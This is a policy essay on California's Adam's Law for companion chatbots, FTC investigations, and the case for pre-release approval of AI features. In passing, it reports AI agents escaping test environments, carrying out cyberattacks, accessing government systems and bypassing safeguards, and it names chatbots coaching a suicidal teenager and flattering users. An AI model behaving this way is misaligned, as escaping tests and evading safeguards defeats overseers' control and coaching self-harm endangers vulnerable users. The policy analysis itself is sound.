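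Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025 and vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, at the same time (Pluribus News, *Newsom vetoes bill restricting youth access to AI chatbots*). AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm or disordered eating. Newsom argued in his veto message that restrictions this broad might end up banning minors from using these tools. His objection was serious because a general-purpose chatbot is foreseeably capable of saying almost anything, and testing cannot prove that it isn't.

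SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026, calls for "reasonable measures" against many of the same harms. It is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died in 2025 after what the legislators who wrote it describe as coaching by ChatGPT. It passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the California Senate's *A Victory for Children*.

### Who is covered, and what they must assess

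Adam's Law keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot as AI that gives human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. The lawyers Eichen and Leong conclude in *Adam's Law* (2026) that the law will probably cover some general-purpose chatbots as well as companion apps. Because the definition depends on what the software can do, the assistant in a messaging app could be covered even if its maker calls it a search tool. The law exempts customer service bots, some video game characters and stand-alone voice assistants. Image editors, search summaries and recommender systems fall outside the definition.

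Adam's Law is mainly about private conversations with a chatbot, which Britain's Online Safety Act mostly leaves out.

A company must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. In apps, companies will mostly use an age signal that another California law requires operating systems and app stores to supply. On the web, they will need other methods, and the state's draft rules reject simply asking users their age. A company that keeps children out must check ages and publish how it does so, but avoids most of the other duties.

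The duty to assess appears in the final text, published by CalMatters (2026). From 1 July 2027, before a company makes a "new or substantially modified" companion chatbot available in California, it must document the risks to children from the chatbot's design, configuration and operation. It must also take measures that reasonably reduce the risks it finds. The assessment has to deal with four groups of harm:

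- foreseeable physical or financial harm
- severe and foreseeable psychological or emotional harm "to a reasonable child"
- highly offensive intrusions on legally protected privacy
- unlawful discrimination.

Companies could use the wording on psychological harm to argue that a vulnerable child's reaction is not the legal test. For example, a chatbot that barely affects most teenagers might severely harm one who is anxious and isolated. But if that harm includes self-harm, it is also physical harm, which has no such limit.

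Adam's Law has better rules on evidence than most comparable laws. The company must summarise the results of its evaluations, explain its methods and name any child safety experts it consulted on new methods. If it relied only on public benchmarks, it must justify not running other tests. But the law sets no pass mark, and the company doesn't have to publish the assessment or send it to anyone. It must publish a child safety policy describing the chatbot's protections, but the policy doesn't have to include test results.

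### What changed before the bill passed

The bill originally required an annual assessment. According to a California Legislature analysis of that version, the assessment had to cover several topics, including differences between age groups and children's known vulnerabilities. The final text treats a nine-year-old and a seventeen-year-old alike as "child users" for this purpose.

| | Earlier version | Adam's Law as signed |
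|---|---|---|
| When to assess | By July 2027, and every year | Before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot |
| What the Attorney General gets | Every audit report | A summary of each audit, and the report on request "for cause" |
| What the public gets | An annual report by the Attorney General on the audits | A high-level summary on the company's website |
| What a harmed family can claim | Damages, including punitive damages | Actual damages, with no mention of punitive ones |

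Tying the assessment to a release is an improvement in one way, because the company can still change the product. But a chatbot already on the market in June 2027 needs no assessment until its next substantial modification, and the company doesn't have to reassess a chatbot if its users change but its software doesn't. The European Union avoids this gap by requiring an assessment annually and before critical changes.

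Lawmakers also added and then removed a general duty to ensure that a chatbot poses no unreasonable risk of these harms to minors. Under that duty, a company that had completed its assessment and adopted every listed safeguard could still have broken the law by offering a chatbot that posed such a risk.

The switch from SB 243 to Adam's Law may also leave a gap. Adam's Law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and repeals SB 243's special duties towards known minors, but most of the duties that replace them don't start until 1 July. For those six months, California appears to have no rule requiring break reminders or measures against sexually explicit chats with minors. The suicide protocol, which protects users of every age, stays in force.

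### Defaults, audits and penalties

If a company lets children use its chatbot, some settings must be protective from the start, and only a parent with a linked account can change them. By default, the chatbot can't carry memories from one conversation into the next (with some exceptions for users aged 16 and 17) or send push notifications. A child can use it for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day. The one-hour limit has no exception for a child who is in the middle of disclosing abuse. These rules will apply to both new and existing chatbots.

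The company must also take reasonable measures to ensure that when the chatbot talks with children, it doesn't simulate romantic interest, claim to have emotions, flatter them excessively, encourage them to rely on it for emotional support or discourage breaks. If the company finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide, it must either alert a linked parent, unless that could put the child in serious danger, or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line.

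A company must have its chatbot independently audited by 1 January 2029, or before first releasing it if that is later, and every two years afterwards. It also needs an audit before releasing a substantial modification if its own assessment shows an increased risk to children. A companion law will require auditors to join a state register from 2029 and meet standards of independence, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

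This is the closest American law comes to an outside check before launch, but the auditor reports on whether the company has suitable policies and follows them, and doesn't approve the chatbot. A team also avoids the extra audit if it rates its update as no riskier than the last version. Until 2032, companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue need no audit. That probably exempts most specialist companion apps, including some of the products that did worst in simulated conversations with suicidal users.

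Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. If a negligent violation affected 100,000 children, the maximum would be $500 million. Among prosecutors, only the Attorney General can ask a court to order the company to change its practices.

Families can sue for damages, a court order or both if a child suffers actual harm because a company broke the rules on crisis response, default settings or the chatbot's behaviour. Emotional harm counts only if the distress is serious. Families can't sue simply because a company skipped its risk assessment, so enforcing that duty depends on prosecutors, who won't routinely see the assessment.

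### When is a chatbot "substantially modified"?

Adam's Law defines a substantial modification as "a new version, new release, or other update" that materially changes the chatbot's functionality or performance, but it doesn't define "materially".

Suppose a messaging app replaces the model behind its chatbot with a newer one. The interface and system prompt stay the same, but the new model may respond differently to thousands of prompts, including a teenager's hints about self-harm. That is a change in performance, and without test results, the company would struggle to show that it is immaterial.

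Adding memory is a clearer case, because remembering last month's conversations is a new function. Switching memory off for children by default probably doesn't change this, because parents can switch it on and the definition refers to the chatbot as a whole. The default could still affect the risk rating in the assessment.

The hardest case is a change to a warmer tone. A designer could add one sentence to the system prompt asking the chatbot to be more affectionate, without changing anything a company would normally list as a feature. But Adam's Law treats flattery, simulated romance and encouraging reliance as dangers to children, so if a warmer chatbot does more of these things, its performance has changed in a way that is relevant under the law. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows how damaging a change in manner can be.

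A company can't know whether a new tone requires a full assessment until it has measured the effect. The practical answer is to run a short, fixed set of child safety tests on every update, including changes to the system prompt, and do a full assessment whenever the results change by more than a set amount. California could issue guidance adopting this approach. Without it, some companies will assess almost every update, while others will treat every change of tone as a matter of style and skip the assessment.

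### Too strict or too weak?

According to a California Assembly analysis, the American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, argued that a twin bill, AB 2023, imposed disproportionate costs on them. The revenue threshold for audits addresses much of that complaint. Small firms are not exempt from the risk assessment, and they shouldn't be, because their chatbots can hurt a child as badly as a large firm's can. Small firms could still reasonably ask the state for a template and a shared set of tests.

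A stronger objection is vagueness, because readers can disagree about whether a message is encouragement or "excessive praise". A company facing penalties per child may make its chatbot curt or ban teenagers. A ban would be cheaper than complying and would have some of the effect that Newsom feared from AB 1064.

The third complaint is that such laws overlap. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 state chatbot safety bills and warns that a patchwork of laws would complicate compliance without protecting children. Ambrose, who writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Adam's Law contains versions of all three, but also the age checks that Ambrose considers ineffective. It reduces duplication by letting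 companies reuse an assessment or audit made under another law if the scope is similar.

So far, the other states' laws overlap less than the number of bills suggests. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes New York's law, S-3008C, as one of the first on companion chatbots. The law requires a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, as California's does. Colorado's 2026 chatbot law requires companies to estimate users' ages, and Eichen and Leong expect largely the same methods to satisfy both states.

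The Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego told lawmakers that AB 2023 didn't go far enough. Supporters of Adam's Law have some reason to agree, since its final text drops the annual assessment and the general duty to avoid unreasonable risk. Restoring the annual assessment would be the most useful change, because it would cover old chatbots and slow changes in how children use them.

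### Free speech

The First Amendment limits how far an American state can restrict speech or force companies to speak. In August 2024, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, a federal appeals court applied it to a duty much like the one in Adam's Law. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, had challenged California's 2022 Age-Appropriate Design Code, which required companies to assess new online services before offering them to children. The court ruled that this requirement was probably unconstitutional because it in effect used companies as censors, by making them judge whether children might see harmful content and then reduce that risk.

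The court also indicated that a duty to report other kinds of risk might be acceptable. Adam's Law seems to have a better chance of being upheld than the 2022 law because its assessment covers injuries caused by using a product, such as physical harm, rather than exposure to disfavoured material. But a chatbot produces words, so assessing psychological harm will partly mean assessing what it says. The Florida judge in *Garcia* was not prepared to treat a chatbot's output as speech at an early stage of the case, but other courts may disagree.

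In September 2025 the same appeals court let California enforce most of a law restricting personalised feeds for minors, but blocked a rule on hiding like counts. Google, Meta and TikTok have since challenged newer limits on feeds and autoplay for under-16s, arguing that the limits override editorial discretion and parents' choices, according to The Dispute Index's *Google, Meta and TikTok challenge California's under-16 feed and autoplay limits* (2026).

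Compulsory warnings have also been challenged in court. A judge blocked a Colorado law requiring them on social media, and NetChoice cited that decision when it sued New York over mental health labels in November 2026, according to Law360's *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*. In *NetChoice Sues New York*, Foster (2026) writes for the group that the state is forcing websites to act as its "mouthpieces". NetChoice has also sued over New York's SAFE for Kids Act and a Vermont children's online law (Dickerson, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*, 2026).

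These cases suggest that some parts of Adam's Law are at greater risk than others. Turning off notifications restricts very little speech, but rules against flattery or claims of emotion apply directly to words, and a daily time limit restricts how long a child can read them. If a court struck down one provision, the rest could survive, because the law states that its parts are severable.

### How the FTC acts without a pre-release rule

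The FTC can act against practices that are deceptive or unfair. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh. "Likely to cause" means the agency needn't wait for someone to be hurt. But companies don't have to tell the FTC about new features, so it usually learns about them from the news or from complaints.

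In Britain, the Information Commissioner could examine Snap's data protection assessment for My AI, Snapchat's chatbot, because the law had required one before launch, whereas the FTC had to build a case that the chatbot itself broke the law. In January 2025, almost two years after My AI's release, the FTC announced that it had referred a complaint to the Justice Department over alleged risks and harms to young users. It didn't publish the complaint. Snap denied the claims, and Andrew Ferguson, a commissioner who became the FTC's chairman days later, objected that the case conflicted with the First Amendment. No public lawsuit had followed by September, when the FTC sent Snap new questions.

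The FTC sent those questions to seven companies that offer chatbots, including Meta, OpenAI, Character.AI's maker and xAI. It used its power to order companies to provide information for a study, which it can do without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. It asked how they test for harm to children before and after release, how they make money from engagement and how they enforce age limits. A company that had done no testing would have to admit it, which gives the others a reason to start testing, but the orders couldn't delay a launch or require a test.

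The FTC's 2026 investigation is broader. On 30 September, the agency confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, 2026). Officials are looking into unfair or deceptive acts, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026).

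The FTC then subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. Each subpoena is more than 50 pages long and covers documents on security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The request for marketing material suggests the FTC may compare what the companies promised with what they knew. But both companies had reported AI agents that escaped from tests and carried out cyberattacks, so the investigation may produce little about chatbots for teenagers.

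The FTC can sometimes create a duty to assess new features by settling a case. Its 2019 order against Facebook, now Meta, requires a privacy review of every new or modified product before launch, with a written record of the decisions. A similar settlement with a chatbot company could require child safety tests before each major update. It would bind only that company, and the FTC would first need enough evidence to bring a case.

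## Should AI features need approval before release?

European, British, Australian and American laws rarely make a platform wait for permission before it launches an AI feature. Some politicians want that to change. In September 2026 a House of Commons committee invited Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to give evidence and said it might ask whether safety testing before release should be compulsory, according to UK Parliament's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026). In November, MPs and peers compared chatbots with medicines and air fryers. Both must meet safety rules before they go on sale, but the rules differ so much that the two comparisons support different laws.

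### Medicines and air fryers

A company that wants to sell a new medicine in Britain needs a licence. It gives the medicines regulator evidence about the medicine's quality, safety and effectiveness, usually including trials on patients. The regulator can refuse the licence if the benefits don't outweigh the risks. The company also needs approval for important changes later.

An air fryer can be sold without a licence. Its maker usually tests it against published standards, keeps the results on file and signs a declaration that it meets the legal safety requirements. Officials can order a dangerous fryer off the market, but they don't normally examine it before it goes on sale. Under the same system, regulators would rely on a chatbot company's own declaration that its product met the requirements, and the company would face penalties if the declaration was false. If chatbots were regulated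 like medicines instead, a regulator could block their release.

Chatbots don't fit well under either product safety standards or the approval rules for medicines. A standard can limit how hot a fryer's handle gets, and each fryer behaves much like the one its maker tested. No comparable standard sets out how a chatbot must reply to a teenager who hints at suicide, and the same chatbot may answer differently an hour later. A medicine trial can measure whether patients with a particular condition get better, but there is no single result to measure for an assistant that helps with homework, jokes and party plans.

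A licence based on the maker's stated purpose would also be easy to avoid. The All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence (2026), an informal group of MPs and peers, concluded from one witness's evidence that the greatest risks in mental health AI come from systems that people use as therapists but that fall just outside the rules for medical devices. Another witness, Dame Til Wykes, reported that models told to behave like therapists did so only about 45% of the time. A licensing law for chatbots would therefore have to cover foreseeable uses as well as advertised ones.

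The British government has preferred to regulate most AI "at the point of use" because the same technology has so many applications. The minister Kanishka Narayan gave this reason in April, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It is a good reason to make rules for features instead of models, but a law that regulates an assistant at the point of use could still require evidence before its release.

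### Five regimes for one assistant

Suppose a messaging app with ten million users, most of them teenagers, plans to add an assistant to group chats. When anyone in a group types the assistant's name and asks a question, it reads the recent messages and replies to everyone. Sooner or later, somebody will ask it to rank the girls in the class by looks, and in another group it will read a message from a pupil hinting that she wants to die.

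The table shows what five regimes, from the lightest to the strictest, would mean for this assistant.

| Regime | What the company must do before launch | Who can stop the launch | What happens when the model is updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability after harm | Nothing specific | The company, or occasionally a court | Nothing, but people hurt by the new version can sue |
| Documented assessment | Write down the risks and the safeguards | The company; a regulator can act later if the assessment is missing or poor | A new assessment if the change is significant |
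| Self-declared conformity | Test against a published standard and sign a declaration | The company, which can't lawfully launch if the assistant fails | The company repeats the relevant tests and renews its declaration |
| Independent audit | Give an outside auditor access and get a pass | The auditor | The auditor checks major changes, and the company tests minor ones |
| Licence | Convince a regulator that the assistant is safe enough | The regulator | Major changes need approval, unless the licence already allows them |

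With liability alone, a company could release an AI feature without waiting for approval. The threat of lawsuits gives it a reason to be careful, but only if injured people can prove their case and the company can pay. Character.AI's bankruptcy shows that a company may not be able to pay. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to combine liability with prevention by creating a legal duty of care and requiring safety tests with published results. It adds that big AI companies have kept only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023, which is a good reason not to rely on promises.

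Requiring a documented assessment would at least make the team think about the ranking request before a pupil types it. Large platforms already have similar duties in the European Union and Britain. The main weakness of this requirement is that, if the law doesn't specify how much risk is too much, a company can describe a serious risk accurately and launch anyway.

Self-declared conformity would set that limit. The company would still run the tests, but a standard would define what counted as a pass. It might require the assistant to refuse degrading requests about group members in 99.5% of test conversations, and to read messages only after somebody has called it. But somebody has to write the standard first. In October, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) described best practice that could later inform formal standards, and said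 the institute, a British government body, wasn't trying to make it compulsory. That work concerns the most advanced models, so a standard for assistants in teenagers' group chats is probably further away.

An independent audit addresses the suspicion that companies mark their own work too generously. Belli (2026), in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, points out that the main AI testing laws in the EU and California let the company choose the method and even define the harmful behaviour. Belli, who co-founded the team at Twitter that studied the ethics of its algorithms, warns that chatbots are harder to audit than social media. Outsiders can study what a feed shows to public profiles, but only the user and the platform can see a private chat. More people would see the group assistant's replies, but an auditor could see them only if users donated their chats or the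 law required the company to provide test access.

The law would also have to protect that access. Belli recalls that Facebook suspended the accounts of researchers who were studying its political advertising in 2021, and that Twitter ended free data access for academics in 2023. Publication matters too. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the MP Liam Byrne told the prime minister that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator had published about its use of AI to keep AI safe. Security may justify some redactions, but a company shouldn't be the only judge of them.

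If the assistant needed a licence, the company could not release it to teenagers until the regulator was satisfied. The regulator could demand more tests, restrict the assistant to adults at first or refuse it altogether. Updates would be the hardest part to handle, but the regulator could approve some in advance, as the US Food and Drug Administration does when it approves a plan for future changes to an AI medical device. The licence could let the company replace the assistant's model whenever the new one passed a fixed set of tests, but require a new application before the assistant began sending private messages.

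### What the Commons committee found

On 18 November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* identified ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. One is the "absence of safety-proof evidence before release". Others are the lack of a definition of acceptable harm, of independent verification of companies' safety claims, and of adequate powers to restrict or halt a release. These gaps need to be closed together, because evidence is of limited use if nobody has decided what level of risk it must rule out, or if a regulator who finds it unconvincing can't act.

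The AI Security Institute tests models only with their developers' voluntary cooperation. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says this guarantees neither access before release nor action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. The Joint Committee on Human Rights had called in September for a new regulator, bans on the most dangerous uses of AI and risk-based rules for the rest. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* that this committee found regulators had no powers to test AI systems before release or to block those with unacceptable risks. That is broadly right, though the Information Commissioner has a limited power to stop a planned use of personal data.

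On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, set out four principles. One was that independent experts should check how developers manage risks, perhaps from inside their laboratories. Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, said the principles echoed its report. Independent checking is closer to an audit than a licence, and none of the principles expressly gives a regulator the power to refuse a launch.

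The committee was mainly concerned with frontier models, the most capable AI models. The incidents it cites involve AI agents that broke out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. Its recommendations can't carry over unchanged to the group assistant, which might run on a small, cheap model that no frontier rule would cover. Even if the assistant ran on a frontier model, the institute might have tested that model for cyberattacks but not for how it treats a fourteen-year-old in front of her friends.

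The committee's broader proposals fit platform features better. The committee suggests that Britain may need to place a legal duty on AI developers to prevent harm, alongside targeted rules for known risks. The platform should share that duty for the assistant, even if another company supplies the model, because the platform decides which messages the assistant reads and who sees the replies.

### Can companies foresee the harm?

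The case for requiring proof before launch depends on four claims about harm from AI features: companies can foresee it, it spreads quickly, it is hard to reverse, and it often falls on people who didn't choose the risk. If all four are true, compensating people afterwards is a poor substitute for preventing the harm.

Much of the harm is now easy to foresee. Grok's users have shown what people will ask an image tool to do to a stranger's photo, and researchers have found many ways chatbots fail teenagers in distress. But *Is “Safety by Design” Ever Feasible in an Uncertain World?* (Howell, 2026), an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that the makers and users of a novel product generally learn together what it does. In Howell's example, the first playgrounds had no safety matting, and people later learned that children who play only on very safe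 equipment can become overconfident elsewhere. If a service proves harmful enough to one group, Howell would rather explicitly ban it for that group, with some duties on users and parents, than rely on design.

This objection is strong for harms that nobody has seen before. It is much weaker for familiar ones, because developers have no excuse for leaving out known safeguards. The group assistant's makers, for example, can learn from other companies' failures before any pupils use the assistant.

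A related objection is that tests are poor predictors of how an assistant will behave after release. Because a clean result can't rule out rare failures, a law that demanded proof of safety in every conversation would ban the whole category. The law could reasonably require only evidence that the assistant refuses to degrade group members and responds properly to hints of suicide, along with the number of tests and the failure rate. A staged rollout could then provide some of the learning that Howell values while few people are exposed to the assistant.

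### Speed, updates and delay

The Joint Committee on Human Rights warns that AI's harms may happen "at a huge scale and very quickly". Our imagined app could release its assistant to ten million people in an afternoon, whereas faulty air fryers have to be delivered to each kitchen separately.

Software companies can also repair their products quickly, and a slow approval process would delay repairs as well as new features. If the company learned that the assistant was giving dangerous advice about fasting, it should fix the system prompt the same day. Urgent safety fixes need an exemption from approval, and the company should report them to the regulator afterwards.

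Delaying a useful feature also deprives people of its benefits. Suppose the assistant brings benefits worth 100 points a month and does harm worth 40, and a review would remove half the harm. These numbers are invented, and putting a life and a homework answer on the same scale is crude, but they show why the length of the review matters. A six-month review loses 6 × (100 − 40) = 360 points of net benefit. It then prevents 20 points of harm a month, so it takes 18 months after release to make up the loss. A two-week review loses about 30 points, which takes about six weeks to make up.

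If the model changes every three months and each change needs another six-month review, the benefits of licensing never outweigh the losses from delay. But delay is a gain when a feature does more harm than good, as it would if the assistant's harm were 120 points a month. The argument about delay therefore depends largely on how long the review takes and how harmful the product might be, and regulators can control only the length of the review.

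### Lasting harm and false assurance

Some harm is permanent. A company can delete a humiliating picture from its servers, but not from thirty classmates' phones, and no payment to a family can reverse a suicide. But many of the things that go wrong with an assistant are far less serious. A bad joke or a wrong kick-off time needs a correction at most, and holding back an entire feature over such mistakes would be excessive. The permanence of some harm is therefore a reason to require companies to prove, before release, that a feature is safe with respect to those particular harms.

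Approval can also make people less careful. If the assistant carried an official mark, parents might assume somebody had checked it for everything, and teachers might stop asking what it tells pupils. In an exchange published by Westminster Brief, the MP Anneliese Dodds said the AI Security Institute's analysis of models before release had not prevented Grok from producing over three million sexualised images. That estimate uses a broad definition, but Dodds is right that testing a model doesn't automatically make a feature safe.

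The example suggests that voluntary tests of models are too weak, which supports requiring approval, but a compulsory test of the wrong thing would have failed too. A regulator could reduce false assurance by approving the finished feature for a stated group of users and publishing what it had tested. A label such as "Approved for group chats among over-16s; not tested as a source of medical advice" would mislead fewer parents than a green tick. Approval also shouldn't protect the company from lawsuits, because the company would then have less reason to look for faults the regulator had missed.

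### People who never chose the risk

One teenager can add an AI assistant to a group chat, and it then reads everyone else's messages even though they didn't ask for it. If classmates ask it to rank a girl, she may not be in the chat, and she can't protect herself by choosing another product because she isn't the one using it.

But approval also takes choices away from people who want the feature. Adults may reasonably accept a blunt or flirtatious chatbot, and a regulator who must approve it first decides what they can read. A government could misuse that power, for example by refusing to approve an assistant that gives accurate information about abortion or repeats criticism of ministers. American courts have been suspicious of even milder requirements that push companies to judge lawful content.

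The law could make it much harder to reject an assistant for its opinions by listing the permitted reasons for refusal, such as missing test results, illegal images or unsafe settings for children, and by requiring published reasons and a quick appeal. Some risk would remain, because testing how a chatbot discusses self-harm unavoidably means judging what it says.

Better design would also weaken the case for approval. If the assistant joined a group only after every member agreed, and read only messages addressed to it, fewer people would face a risk they hadn't chosen. The girl outside the chat would still need protection, so the company would have to show that the assistant refused to rank her.

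### Matching the rules to risk and reach

Licensing every feature would require many officials. If 200 platforms each made ten significant changes a year, and each application took two reviewers three weeks, the reviews would take 12,000 person-weeks a year. That would occupy about 270 full-time reviewers working 45 weeks a year, not counting staff to investigate complaints. Fees could pay their salaries, but recruiting them may be harder. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that AI safety can't be managed unless the government assembles the right skills.

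A uniform rule would hurt small companies most. If the evidence for a licence cost £200,000, an app with ten million users would pay 2p per user, while one with 10,000 would pay £20 per user. Large platforms might accept a rule that kept new competitors out. But exempting every small company would be a mistake. Americans for Responsible Innovation warn that teenagers may move to chatbots with fewer safeguards, often without their parents' knowledge.

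The rules should scale with both risk and reach, so that a small company escapes the heavier duties only if its feature is also fairly safe. Food law is a useful model. Belli recommends the EU's version, in which the law defines "safe", businesses are responsible for meeting that definition and keep documented procedures, and officials take samples to check. Most food goes on sale without individual approval, so regulators can concentrate on unfamiliar ingredients such as new additives, which need authorisation first.

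An AI recipe assistant with 5,000 adult users might need only a short written assessment. A companion chatbot aimed at lonely teenagers should need an independent audit however few users it has, with public money or shared tests to reduce the cost for small firms. A licence makes most sense where a product has a definite purpose and failure could be very serious. A chatbot that offers to treat depression meets both conditions, because regulators can measure whether it works and people who rely on it may forgo other treatment.

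The group assistant falls between the recipe assistant and the depression chatbot. It has a very large young audience, but most of its uses are harmless and its model will change often. The company should have to show that the assistant passes published tests for the worst foreseeable harms, send the results to the regulator by launch day, and start with a small share of adult users. An auditor should then check the assistant before it reaches millions of teenagers. The regulator wouldn't need to approve each new version, but it should be able to switch the assistant off within hours while it investigates a serious fault.
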